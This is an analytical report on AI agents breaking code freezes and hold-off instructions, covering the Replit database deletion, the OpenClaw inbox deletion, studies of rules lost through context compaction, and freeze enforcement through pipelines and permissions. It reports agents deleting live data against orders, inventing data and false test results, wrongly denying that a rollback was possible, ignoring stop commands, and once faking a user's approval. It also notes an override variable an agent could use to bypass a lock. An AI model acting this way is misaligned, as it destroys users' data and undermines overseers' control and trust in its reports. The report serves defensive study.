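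Accounts differ on whether Lemkin was present when the records were deleted. According to Fast Company, he told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find the records gone. According to JikGuard's *Bad vibes*, he declared a freeze, went to bed, and worked with the agent throughout the next day before the deletion.

### Which command the agent ran

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The exact command is less certain. The agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push", which normally changes a database's structure to match the app's code and can delete tables and their records.

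But parts of the agent's account are hard to reconcile. It wrote that it ran the command because the database already appeared empty and Drizzle, the tool behind the command, had reported "No changes detected." If the database was already empty, something else had emptied it, and if there were no changes to make, the command shouldn't have deleted anything. Database logs could show what removed the records and when, but the screenshots don't include any. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Masad promised a postmortem.

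The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word that many news reports repeated. The model generated this explanation afterwards, when Lemkin pressed it. A model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true, so the word isn't evidence of a cause. Lemkin also supplied some of the wording in his questions. He asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and it agreed.

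### What Lemkin lost and got back

According to the agent's messages, the deleted records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and SaaStr repeats these figures in its account. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work". Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days, though the records may have taken longer to collect.

According to 80 Level, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. It later told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit couldn't roll a database back. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reverses database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. SFist reports that Replit attributed the false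 claim to hallucination. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up what it had done. Geeks Around Globe reports that the agent created 4,000 fake users after the deletion to make the system look normal. But at least some of the invented data probably came before the deletion, because TechTarget quotes Lemkin complaining about fake data and false test reports "all day" on 17 July.

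The best-known detail of the case is Lemkin's remark that he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on what he had told it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) puts the remark right after his complaint about the 4,000 invented people, which suggests that he had forbidden fake data. SaaStr instead links the eleven warnings to code changes during freezes. Neither account shows that he gave eleven warnings against deleting the database.

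### Whether the platform could enforce a freeze

On 18 July Lemkin wrote that he couldn't get the agent to respect a freeze for more than "a chat or two", even with a more detailed prompt. The Register reports that he concluded on 20 July that nobody could enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps like Replit. He added that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this, in their first exchange of the day.

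This conclusion was reasonable for his own set-up, where the freeze existed only in the prompt and the agent could still write to everything. It doesn't show that a platform can't enforce a freeze, and within days Replit began restricting what its agent could access.

| Replit's change | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Separate development and live databases | Yes, because the agent would have had access only to the development copy |
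| A planning mode, in which the agent can't change code or data | Only if Lemkin had been using it at the time |
| Giving the agent Replit's documentation | No, but the agent might have given correct advice about recovery |
| Simpler restoring of earlier versions | No, but it would have shortened the repair |

Before the deletion, one database served both testing and live use. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes Replit's separation of the two as a beta release. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express in *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that developers could already separate them by hand, but that Replit would now do it automatically and the agent could no longer modify live data "under any circumstance". SaaStr agrees that this change would have prevented the deletion.

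Replit advises developers to have each deployment apply their changes to the live database's structure. If an agent wrote a faulty change, the next deployment could still damage live records, so a freeze would have to block deployments too. The spokesperson also warned that developers must control access to any outside systems they connect.

Replit (2025) introduced the planning mode on 5 September. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, users select it from a menu, and the agent switches back to building once they approve its plan. On the day of the deletion, Lemkin wanted the agent to rewrite pages, so he would have had to leave planning mode for much of the day. By November 2026, Replit was telling users they could plan "without a separate mode" by asking the agent to wait before implementing anything. A user who relies on that request again has a prompt-only freeze.

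### Yue's inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been using the personal agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox, which it had managed well for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

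The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison describes a screenshot of one of its commands, with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and had sent two more orders to stop by 6:03. The agent kept going, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes.

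Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. This is plausible, because she had given the instruction only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that a rule in OpenClaw's memory file would have survived compaction.

Compaction doesn't easily explain everything, though. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent must have misread or lost the task as well as the prohibition. She told other users she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she hadn't "figured out" that part yet.

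Compaction is an even weaker explanation for why her orders to stop failed, since she sent them while the agent was deleting. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop" as a command. All her messages contained other words, so the software may have treated them as ordinary conversation.

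The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered that it needed her approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply does not rule out the compaction theory, because Yue's question had just restated the rule and the agent could have agreed without having kept any record of it.

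It is also unclear how much she lost. The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the researcher Kate Crawford later told the audience at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The command in the screenshot was narrower than that. TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what had happened, as it notes in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*.

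### Different causes, different remedies

| | Lemkin's database | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make no changes without permission | Suggest deletions, but wait for approval |
| Where the instruction was | In the chat and, according to the agent, in a project file | In the chat |
| Likely cause | Unknown | Compaction, according to Yue |
| Confirmation from anyone else | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion | None beyond her screenshots |
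| What ended the incident | A rollback restored the data | Yue shut down the agent's processes |

If Yue is right about the cause, putting the rule in the memory file might have saved her emails. That might not have helped Lemkin, whose rule was apparently in a file already and may have been less than a day old. Limiting what the agents could do would have worked in both cases, whatever the cause. For example, an email account that let Yue's agent read messages but not delete them would have left her inbox intact. Running the same task with and without compaction could test Yue's explanation.

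Neither case is good evidence for restricting agents to office hours, because Lemkin was working with his agent on the day of the deletion and Yue was questioning hers while it was still deleting emails. Her case shows that a responder also needs a reliable way to stop the agent, preferably one that works from a phone.

### What the cases reveal about frequency

One confirmed case is enough to show that a written freeze doesn't guarantee an agent will hold off. Nobody can estimate from two incidents how often agents break such instructions, because the numbers of unreported breaches and obeyed freezes are unknown.

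Suppose that one breach in fifty becomes public, so that the two public cases represent 100 breaches. Agents would then have broken 10% of instructions to hold off if people had given 1,000 of them, or 0.001% if people had given ten million, and the public record is consistent with either rate.

These two stories also spread for reasons unrelated to how common such failures are. Lemkin was already posting daily about his experiment. Yue's job made her mishap embarrassing, and her post drew close to 10 million views. A company whose agent breaks a freeze has good reason to keep quiet, particularly if it can restore the data, and freezes that agents obey rarely make the news.

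Counting entries in incident databases wouldn't solve this, and the entries can be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, wrongly describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent. Many reports also leave out details that matter for time rules. The Daily Star reports that engineer Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages, but it doesn't give the hour or say whether he had told the agent to wait.

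Lemkin's posts describe repeated breaches over several days, which suggests a high failure rate for his set-up. But they cover only one user, one project and models from 2025, and he didn't count the times the agent complied. A company could get a more useful rate from its own records by finding the tasks that gave an agent a reason to make a forbidden change and calculating the share in which it tried to make one.

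## Experiments on whether a prohibition in the prompt survives a long session

Unlike incidents, experiments can show how often agents break an instruction to hold off, because the researchers know how many agents received it. In several studies from 2026, researchers gave agents a rule early in a session, let the session grow longer, and then gave them an opportunity to break it. None of the rules was a change freeze, but some were similar, such as a ban on deleting emails without approval.

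A freeze stated only in the prompt can fail in two ways as a session gets longer. The notice may stay in the context window but have less influence on what the model does, or compaction may remove it. Keeping the text through compaction prevents only the second failure.

### Rules that fade

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated conversations about a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and software checked the reply against each rule.

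In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Gamage published results for each rule in four models. The table shows the results from conversations without extra tools, and each figure is based on about 30 trials.

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Required closing label, turn 25 |
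|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results only partly support Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. Qwen usually left out the required closing label. In the three models that struggled with the ban on bullet points, compliance with the other four prohibitions at turn 25 was at least 93% in ten of the twelve cases. The main exception was Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks, at 53%. Gemma was almost unaffected, with two violations in 363 trials, and Gamage could not establish why.

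Models' compliance fell most for rules against things they do by habit when writing a technical report. Similarly, an agent whose tasks normally end in a deployment may be more likely to break a change freeze than one that only reads logs.

Gamage's explanation is that the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text accumulates. The experiment couldn't rule out another possibility, that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number gives the model an example to follow, whereas a reply without bullet points gives it no such example, and a single lapse gives it a bad one. If this is right, an agent that deploys once during a freeze becomes more likely to deploy again.

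The amount of text in the conversation predicted failures much better than the number of turns did. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 60% to 10%. Length was at most part of the cause in two other models, where neutral descriptions of similar length accounted for 38% of the tools' effect in one and none in the other.

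This study is only indirect evidence about freezes. Breaking a formatting rule harms nobody, and a model might take a ban on deployments more seriously. Many of the models were old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so its failures were not a gradual decline. The models also read the rules only once, from a file, so the results don't show how well they would follow a rule in the system prompt.

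Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, also tested rules about actions, such as a rule to draft emails but never send them. They put a rule at the start of a session of about 100,000 tokens, left the session uncompacted, and then made a request designed to make the model break it. On six rules whose violation was visible in the model's reply or tool call, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b complied 73% of the time, compared with 28% acceptable behavior when it was given no rule. When the researchers replaced the history with a short summary and put the rule after it, compliance was 99.7%. The model could follow the rules, but did so less reliably when they were far back in a long session.

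Newer models may keep following rules for longer in a session, but the evidence is thin. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave a one-page rules file to four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. Dhuri tested whether the agents wrote faulty code more often in the third step of a task than in the first, which would suggest that the rules were losing their effect. The rate of suspected faults rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance, and every suspected fault that Dhuri checked by hand was a false alarm.

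### Rules that compaction removes

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which compares ways of compacting a coding agent's history, describes a compaction summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. This helps explain why rules go missing from summaries. An agent halfway through a database upgrade will obviously need the file names and the next step, but a rule about deployments looks less useful if no deployment is due for hours.

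Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still followed a rule after the harness compacted the session history. Each simulated session began with a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After several routine tasks and then the compaction, the user asked for something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked whether the model's tool call broke the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models.

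| Model | Violations with no rule | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule it could still see, so fading caused no violations in these fairly short sessions. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of sessions, nearly two-thirds as often as models that had never received them. Chen had three other models judge whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted sessions. The models broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where the summary contained it and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

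Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of sessions when its summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back. In another test, one model wrote the summary and a different one carried on from it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries and in 7% when it worked from its own. Its good score in the table came from writing better summaries, not from acting more cautiously. A company that changes which model writes its summaries should test its agents again, even if the model doing the work stays the same.

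The harness also affects the violation rate. GLM-5.1's rate was 70% with the standard summariser from LangMem, a toolkit for managing agents' memory. Hostile text that an agent reads can also cause a summary to omit a rule.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or an approved cloud region, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A freeze is mostly like the company policies, because deploying a tested change is normally good work and the freeze notice is the only reason not to do it on 27 December.

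Where the rule was written mattered just as much. In tests of the five company policies on three models, violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was a user instruction, 45 points when it was a memory entry and 33 points when it came from a tool. The system prompt is therefore the channel where a freeze notice is safest from removal, provided that the harness resends the prompt in full.

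Chen's summaries were unusually short, which probably makes the 30% figure too high for many real harnesses. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But the sessions were also short, and a real summary may have to cover twenty times as much text.

### Deleted emails in 30 sessions out of 100

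Wang and colleagues used longer sessions in an experiment based on the loss of Summer Yue's emails. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 messages, asked it to suggest what to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The session reached 100,000 tokens before the agent could read the whole inbox, and the harness then compacted the session. Next, the agent received a message such as "Keep going", which didn't authorise any deletion.

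No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them. Summaries lost the instruction even though the prompt for writing them had a section specifically for the user's constraints.

Wang and colleagues produced the 100 sessions by running the first part 20 times and continuing each run five times, with a different message each time. The sessions were therefore not fully independent, and the result rests on only 20 summaries. The experiment also had no comparison group that continued without compaction. Agents might be more inclined to delete emails late in the job, after reading most of the inbox, whether or not they still have the rule.

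In a third set of sessions, the researchers continued from the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent then deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30. The missing instruction therefore caused many of the deletions, but not all of them. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

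The researchers also tested 15 other rules in chats, tool-using sessions and long research tasks. On average, summaries and other forms of compaction kept only 17% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share kept ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the type of session and the summary prompt, so the choice of model alone doesn't determine whether a rule will survive.

In tool-using sessions, the best combination of an open model and prompt kept 36% of rules given in the first message, but 80% of those given in the last message before compaction. Marking a rule as important usually helped, but most rules were still lost. In sessions of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. A freeze notice is therefore most vulnerable when someone mentions it early in a long session.

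### What real coding sessions lose

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions of people working with a coding agent. They extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the session, then checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions overall, a far higher share than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

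Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build. They dropped 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 36.8% of those that limited what the agent could change, as a freeze does.

Salle and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the difference. An agent that loses a description of the payment page can often recover it from the half-finished code, but an instruction given in chat not to touch the payment service is not recorded in any file. The agent can also continue its task without that instruction, so nothing reveals the loss.

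A second language model, which judged the same summaries more strictly, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. In both sets of judgments, limits and working instructions disappeared much more often than descriptions of features. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was small. It contained only 39 working instructions, for example.

### After ten compactions

A job that runs over a weekend may go through many compactions, and each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues studied this by having agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The instructions contained three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original program. The harness requested that every summary include the user's constraints.

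The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, so 69% survived. If every later summary lost rules at the same rate, the share left would be:

share left = 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 ..., with one factor for each compaction

After ten compactions, this gives less than 3%. The actual losses were much slower.

| Compaction | Average number of rules missing | Share left | Share left at a constant rate |
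|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 of 3 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 of 3 | 36% | 2.6% |
| 15th | 2.41 of 3 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 of 3 | 12% | Less than 0.01% |

One likely reason is that a rule that survives the first summary is easier to keep in the next. The rule is no longer buried in a long history, and it may now be under a heading such as "Instructions", which the model can copy.

Another possible explanation is that models differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Codex lost all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Opus never did. An average over such different models falls quickly at first, as the worst ones lose their rules, and then levels off. Suppose half the runs keep 95% of their remaining rules at each compaction and the other half keep 43%. The first summaries would again contain 69%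 of the rules, but 30% would be left after ten compactions. That is close to the 36% Salle and colleagues found, even though each group's rate stays constant.

The mix of runs also changes, because only long runs reach a tenth compaction. With the lowest limit on session length, Opus averaged about 5 compactions per run across all the study's tasks, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Codex about 28. Later summaries therefore probably come mostly from the two GPT models, which lose more rules. This lowers the average at the tenth compaction, so it can't explain why so many rules remained. The fall within a single run is probably smaller than the overall fall from 69% to 36%.

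In an extreme case, the change in the mix of runs could produce the whole fall. For example, some runs might always have 90% of their rules and others always 20%. If the first kind made up 70% of runs at the first compaction but only 20% at the tenth, the average would drop from 69% to 34% without any run losing a rule in between. To measure the real compounding, researchers would have to follow the same runs from the first compaction to the tenth.

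Chen repeated compaction under controlled conditions, and violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Repeated compaction can therefore greatly increase violations, but neither study gives a rate that a company could apply to its own agents.

### When a lost rule leads to a breach

An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Salle and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule on the rebuilding tasks did so before any compaction, usually within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. Preserving the rules through compaction wouldn't have prevented those breaches.

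The GPT models showed the opposite pattern. Of their 21 rule-breaking runs, only 1 had a violation before the first compaction, and 15 had one after a summary that left out the relevant rule. But their summaries left out most rules, so this could be a coincidence. After a summary, agents broke 0.6% of the rules it had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be chance.

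In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. This difference could also be due to chance. Among instructions that limited what the agent could change, agents broke none of the 6 that were dropped and 1 of the 19 that were kept.

These results seem to conflict with Chen's, in which losing the rule raised violations from zero to 40%. The main difference is probably that Chen always followed compaction with a request to do the forbidden thing, while an agent rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online. During a freeze, the risk depends on the agent's job. An agent that investigates old faults may never have a reason to break the freeze, but one that normally deploys each change it finishes will have one, as Chen's agents did.

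A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a company with thirty agents of the second kind. Suppose it announces a freeze in each agent's chat, and each session goes through one compaction before a change is ready to deploy. If 36.8% of the agents lose the notice and 40% of those deploy, the company would have about four breaches:

30 × 0.368 × 0.40 = 4.4

The two rates come from different studies and models, so the real number could be much higher or lower. It would also be higher if some agents lost the rule in a later compaction.

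### Keeping the rule in place

The researchers tested several remedies, all of which leave the agent's permissions as they were.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for the user's rules in the summary | In long chats, retention rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another (Wang and colleagues) |
| Restate the rule once after compaction | Sessions with deleted emails fell from 30 to 13 in 100 (Wang and colleagues) |
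| Extract rules into a separate list | The list kept 90% to 95% of rules (Wang and colleagues) |
| Pin the rule, so that the harness adds it again after every compaction | Violations fell from 30% to 0% (Chen) |

Changing the summarization prompt is the easiest remedy but the least reliable. Salle and colleagues had already instructed the model to include constraints in its summaries, and the summaries still left them out.

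Wang and colleagues extracted rules automatically by using a small language model to check each user message for lasting instructions. The harness added the resulting list after every summary. When the main model then had to choose between an acceptable and a forbidden response, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% from the summary alone. Guessing would give 50%, so the rules had almost no effect without the list.

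This design has some gaps when the rule is a change freeze. The extractor reads only what users write, so it would miss a notice in a ticket or project file. It also reduces each rule to one sentence, which might leave out the exemptions or the end date. The researchers describe how it adds rules but not how it removes them, so the agent might keep obeying a freeze that the company has lifted.

Pinning avoids the first two problems, because somebody chooses the text and the harness repeats it word for word. Chen's pinned rules took up about 47 tokens each. A full freeze notice would use several times that, which is still very little in a long session. The pinned text worked even among 15 unrelated rules, and it didn't make the models too cautious. They completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was in the session but not pinned. The company would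 still have to update the pinned notice when the freeze changes and delete it when the freeze ends.

Pinning eliminated violations, while restating the rule left 13 sessions with deletions. The difference may be due to how recently each agent had seen the rule. Chen made the forbidden request straight after compaction, when the pinned rule was still recent. Wang and colleagues' agent saw the restated rule once and could then work through up to 100,000 tokens, which could have weakened the rule's effect. The model and task also differed, so this is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that a harness should repeat the freeze notice just before any step that could deploy a change, as well as after compaction.

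Gamage also recommends restating rules at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5, but does not report testing this. By those turns, the models were already breaking the bullet-point rule half the time, so a change freeze would need restating much sooner.

### Newer models and real freezes

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on change freezes specifically. The compaction studies also used models that companies have since replaced, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that newer models write better summaries, because GPT-5.4 lost fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, and Opus 4.6 lost fewer than either. But they point out that the models' larger context windows, or the training that came with them, could also explain the difference.

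The closest test of a freeze involves approvals withdrawn during a task. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gave five models tasks such as updating a support ticket, and a prompt explaining when they were allowed to act. In some runs, the approval or another fact that permission depended on changed before the agent made the update. When the agents received notice of the change in time, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models nearly always held off, while Qwen and Gemma did so less often. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking.

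This is encouraging for a company that sends its agents a clear notice at the right moment, but it doesn't show whether they would still hold off two days and several compactions later. A company could test this by giving agents a freeze notice on a test copy of its systems, letting them work until the harness has compacted the session several times, and then giving them a finished change that they would normally deploy. Some agents should get the notice in the chat and others in the system prompt. The test should also include changes that the freeze allows, so that an agent that refuses everything doesn't pass.

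Chen's models committed no violations in 189 sessions with pinned rules, but a true violation rate as high as 1.6% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, agents that finished 600 changes during a Christmas freeze, each in its own session, would deploy nine or ten of them despite the freeze.

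## Enforcing a freeze outside the model

An agent that has lost its freeze notice can't break the freeze if other software refuses the change. This requires a calendar of freeze dates, a check just before the action, and a way to refuse or delay the action. GitLab, whose software stores code and runs release pipelines for many companies, freezes its own services this way and publishes most of the details.

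### How GitLab locks its releases

GitLab's *Change Management* describes two kinds of Production Change Lock. A soft lock applies every weekend and blocks riskier infrastructure changes, but developers can still deploy most code if they coordinate with the engineer on call. A hard lock applies over Thanksgiving and from 20 December to 5 January. It blocks every deployment, infrastructure change and feature-flag change on the live site, except those that help resolve a serious incident.

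On Runway, GitLab's internal platform for deploying services, a lock works as follows:

1. Infrastructure staff add the start and end of the lock to a shared calendar, and managers from the release team review the entry.
2. A new version of a service reaches its deployment pipeline.
3. Before deploying, the pipeline runs a program that compares the current time with the locks that apply to that service.
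4. If no lock is in force, the deployment goes ahead. If one is, the check fails and the pipeline stops.

According to GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, a tag limits a lock to one department or group, and a service on Runway follows locks tagged "delivery" unless its owners choose other tags. When GitLab introduced this choice, in *feat: Allow service projects to select which change lock tag to use*, owners could also turn the check off by leaving the tag empty. Finding out what a lock covers therefore requires checking each service's settings as well as the calendar.

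Service owners can also bypass an active lock by setting the CHANGE_LOCK_OVERRIDE variable. GitLab warns that this ability is not an exemption from a hard lock, which a senior director or a delegate must approve. But the override works whether or not anyone has approved the deployment. An agent trying to fix a failed pipeline might find the override and use it, so companies should not give agents permission to set the variable.

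### Products that block and products that only report

Three widely available products offer freeze calendars, but they differ in how much they enforce.

| Product | What happens when a freeze begins | Does it block changes by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab deploy freeze | GitLab sets a variable, CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE | No. Each deployment job has to stop when it finds the variable |
| Argo CD sync windows | Argo CD refuses to update the applications covered | Yes, for updates made through Argo CD |
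| AWS Change Calendar | The calendar's state changes from OPEN to CLOSED | Only for the AWS Systems Manager tools linked to it |

GitLab's deploy freeze, which is separate from its Production Change Lock, doesn't block deployments itself. GitLab's *Releases* shows that the freeze only sets a variable, so a job deploys as usual unless it has a condition that checks for that variable. The feature is easy to misunderstand because GitLab's *Deployment safety* states that no deployment can run during a freeze. In GitLab's *Docs - product feedback*, a user reported that even after they copied the documented example, the variable appeared but the job still ran.

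The deploy freeze also applies to only one project at a time. To cover a whole group, GitLab (2024) suggested a script that copies the freeze into every project. A company with 200 services would have to rerun the script whenever it added a service, or the new one would have no freeze.

Argo CD updates running software to match a description stored in a code repository, and each update is called a sync. According to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*, a "deny" window blocks both automatic and manual syncs, though an administrator can choose to allow manual ones. If an "allow" window and a "deny" window overlap, syncs are blocked. Once an application has an allow window, it can sync only while one is open, so adding a one-hour window on Wednesday to an application that had none blocks syncs for the rest of the week.

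AWS lets a company keep its calendar open except during freezes, or closed except during change windows. Systems Manager, a set of tools for maintaining many servers, can follow the calendar directly. Any other program has to query it, and nothing stops a program that doesn't. AWS's *GetCalendarState* describes the query, which returns OPEN or CLOSED and can also return when the calendar will next switch between them. A query of several calendars returns OPEN only if all of them are open.

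### Three places for the check

Each of these products mainly protects one route to the live system. A company can put its freeze check in the release pipeline, in the agent's permissions, or in the harness, where it can examine each tool call.

A pipeline check applies to agents and engineers alike, regardless of how the agent works. But an agent that can edit the file that defines the pipeline could remove the check. GitLab recommends keeping that file in a separate project, where developers can use it but only people with extra permissions can change it.

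Permissions can enforce a freeze closer to the system at risk. If the agent's database account becomes read-only at 18:00, the database refuses a deletion whether the agent sends it through a tool, a script or a scheduled job. But the agent needs its own account. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their own logins with agents. If an engineer does this, the company can't make the agent's access read-only without also restricting the engineer's. The post also points out that even an agent with strictly limited access may find forgotten credentials and use them.

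A policy check on each tool call can be more selective. Before carrying out the model's request, the harness sends the tool's name, the target and other details to separate software, which allows or refuses the call. The check could let an agent search an inbox but not send from it. NIST mentions AuthZEN, a standard format for exchanging these requests and decisions. The check works less well with a command line, where the request may be to run "cleanup.py" with no indication that the script deletes customer records. It also covers only agents that use that harness.

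The table compares the three places for five actions.

| Agent's action | Release pipeline | Agent's permissions | Check on each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge code | Doesn't stop the merge, only the release that follows | Stops it if the agent loses the right to merge | Stops it if the agent uses a checked tool |
| Release a new version | Stops it if every release uses the pipeline | Stops a direct release, but not one that a merge starts automatically | Same as for permissions, unless the rule also blocks merges |
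| Write to a live database | Doesn't stop a command sent directly | Stops it if the account is read-only | Stops it if the check can recognise the command |
| Edit a live setting | Stops it only if settings go through the pipeline | Stops it if the agent can't write to the settings | Stops it if the agent uses a checked tool |
| Send an email | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if sending needs a separate permission | Stops it if the agent uses a checked tool |

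The second row matters most for companies that deploy automatically after a merge. The pipeline has its own credentials, so revoking the agent's credentials doesn't stop the release. A pipeline check and read-only credentials together cover the first four rows reasonably well if every agent has its own account. A pipeline check alone would not have stopped a command like the one Lemkin's agent said it had run.

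Companies can also block one type of change at an earlier stage. GitLab's *Database upgrade DDL lock* describes how the company stops developers from merging changes to the database's structure during a database upgrade, while other releases continue. This is useful for agents because it blocks the change before it joins a queue.

### Permissions that expire

Read-only permissions take effect on time only if the agent's old permissions stop working. Many systems give a program a token, a digital pass that works until it expires. Suppose a company issues tokens that last eight hours and stops issuing them when its freeze begins at 18:00. An agent that received one at 17:30 could keep changing things until 01:30, which at five changes an hour means about 37 changes. The company can avoid this by limiting each token's life:

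expiry time = the earlier of (time of issue + normal lifetime) and the start of the freeze

This works only for a freeze that the company has already scheduled. If managers declare one without notice, somebody has to revoke the existing tokens, or the agent keeps its access until they expire. A fifteen-minute token lifetime is therefore much safer than an eight-hour one. According to NHI Management Group, such controls commonly fail because live systems still accept old tokens.

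Official advice supports short-lived access, mainly to limit the damage from attackers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker could exploit the outdated approval. An agent that started work before a freeze could also use an outdated approval by accident. The agencies recommend a central policy decision for each action and an expiry time on any authority that one agent passes to another. They also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out much of the work that makes a freeze necessary. According to Insurance Business's *Five Eyes warning*, the guidance also calls for just-in-time credentials, which an agent receives only when it needs them.

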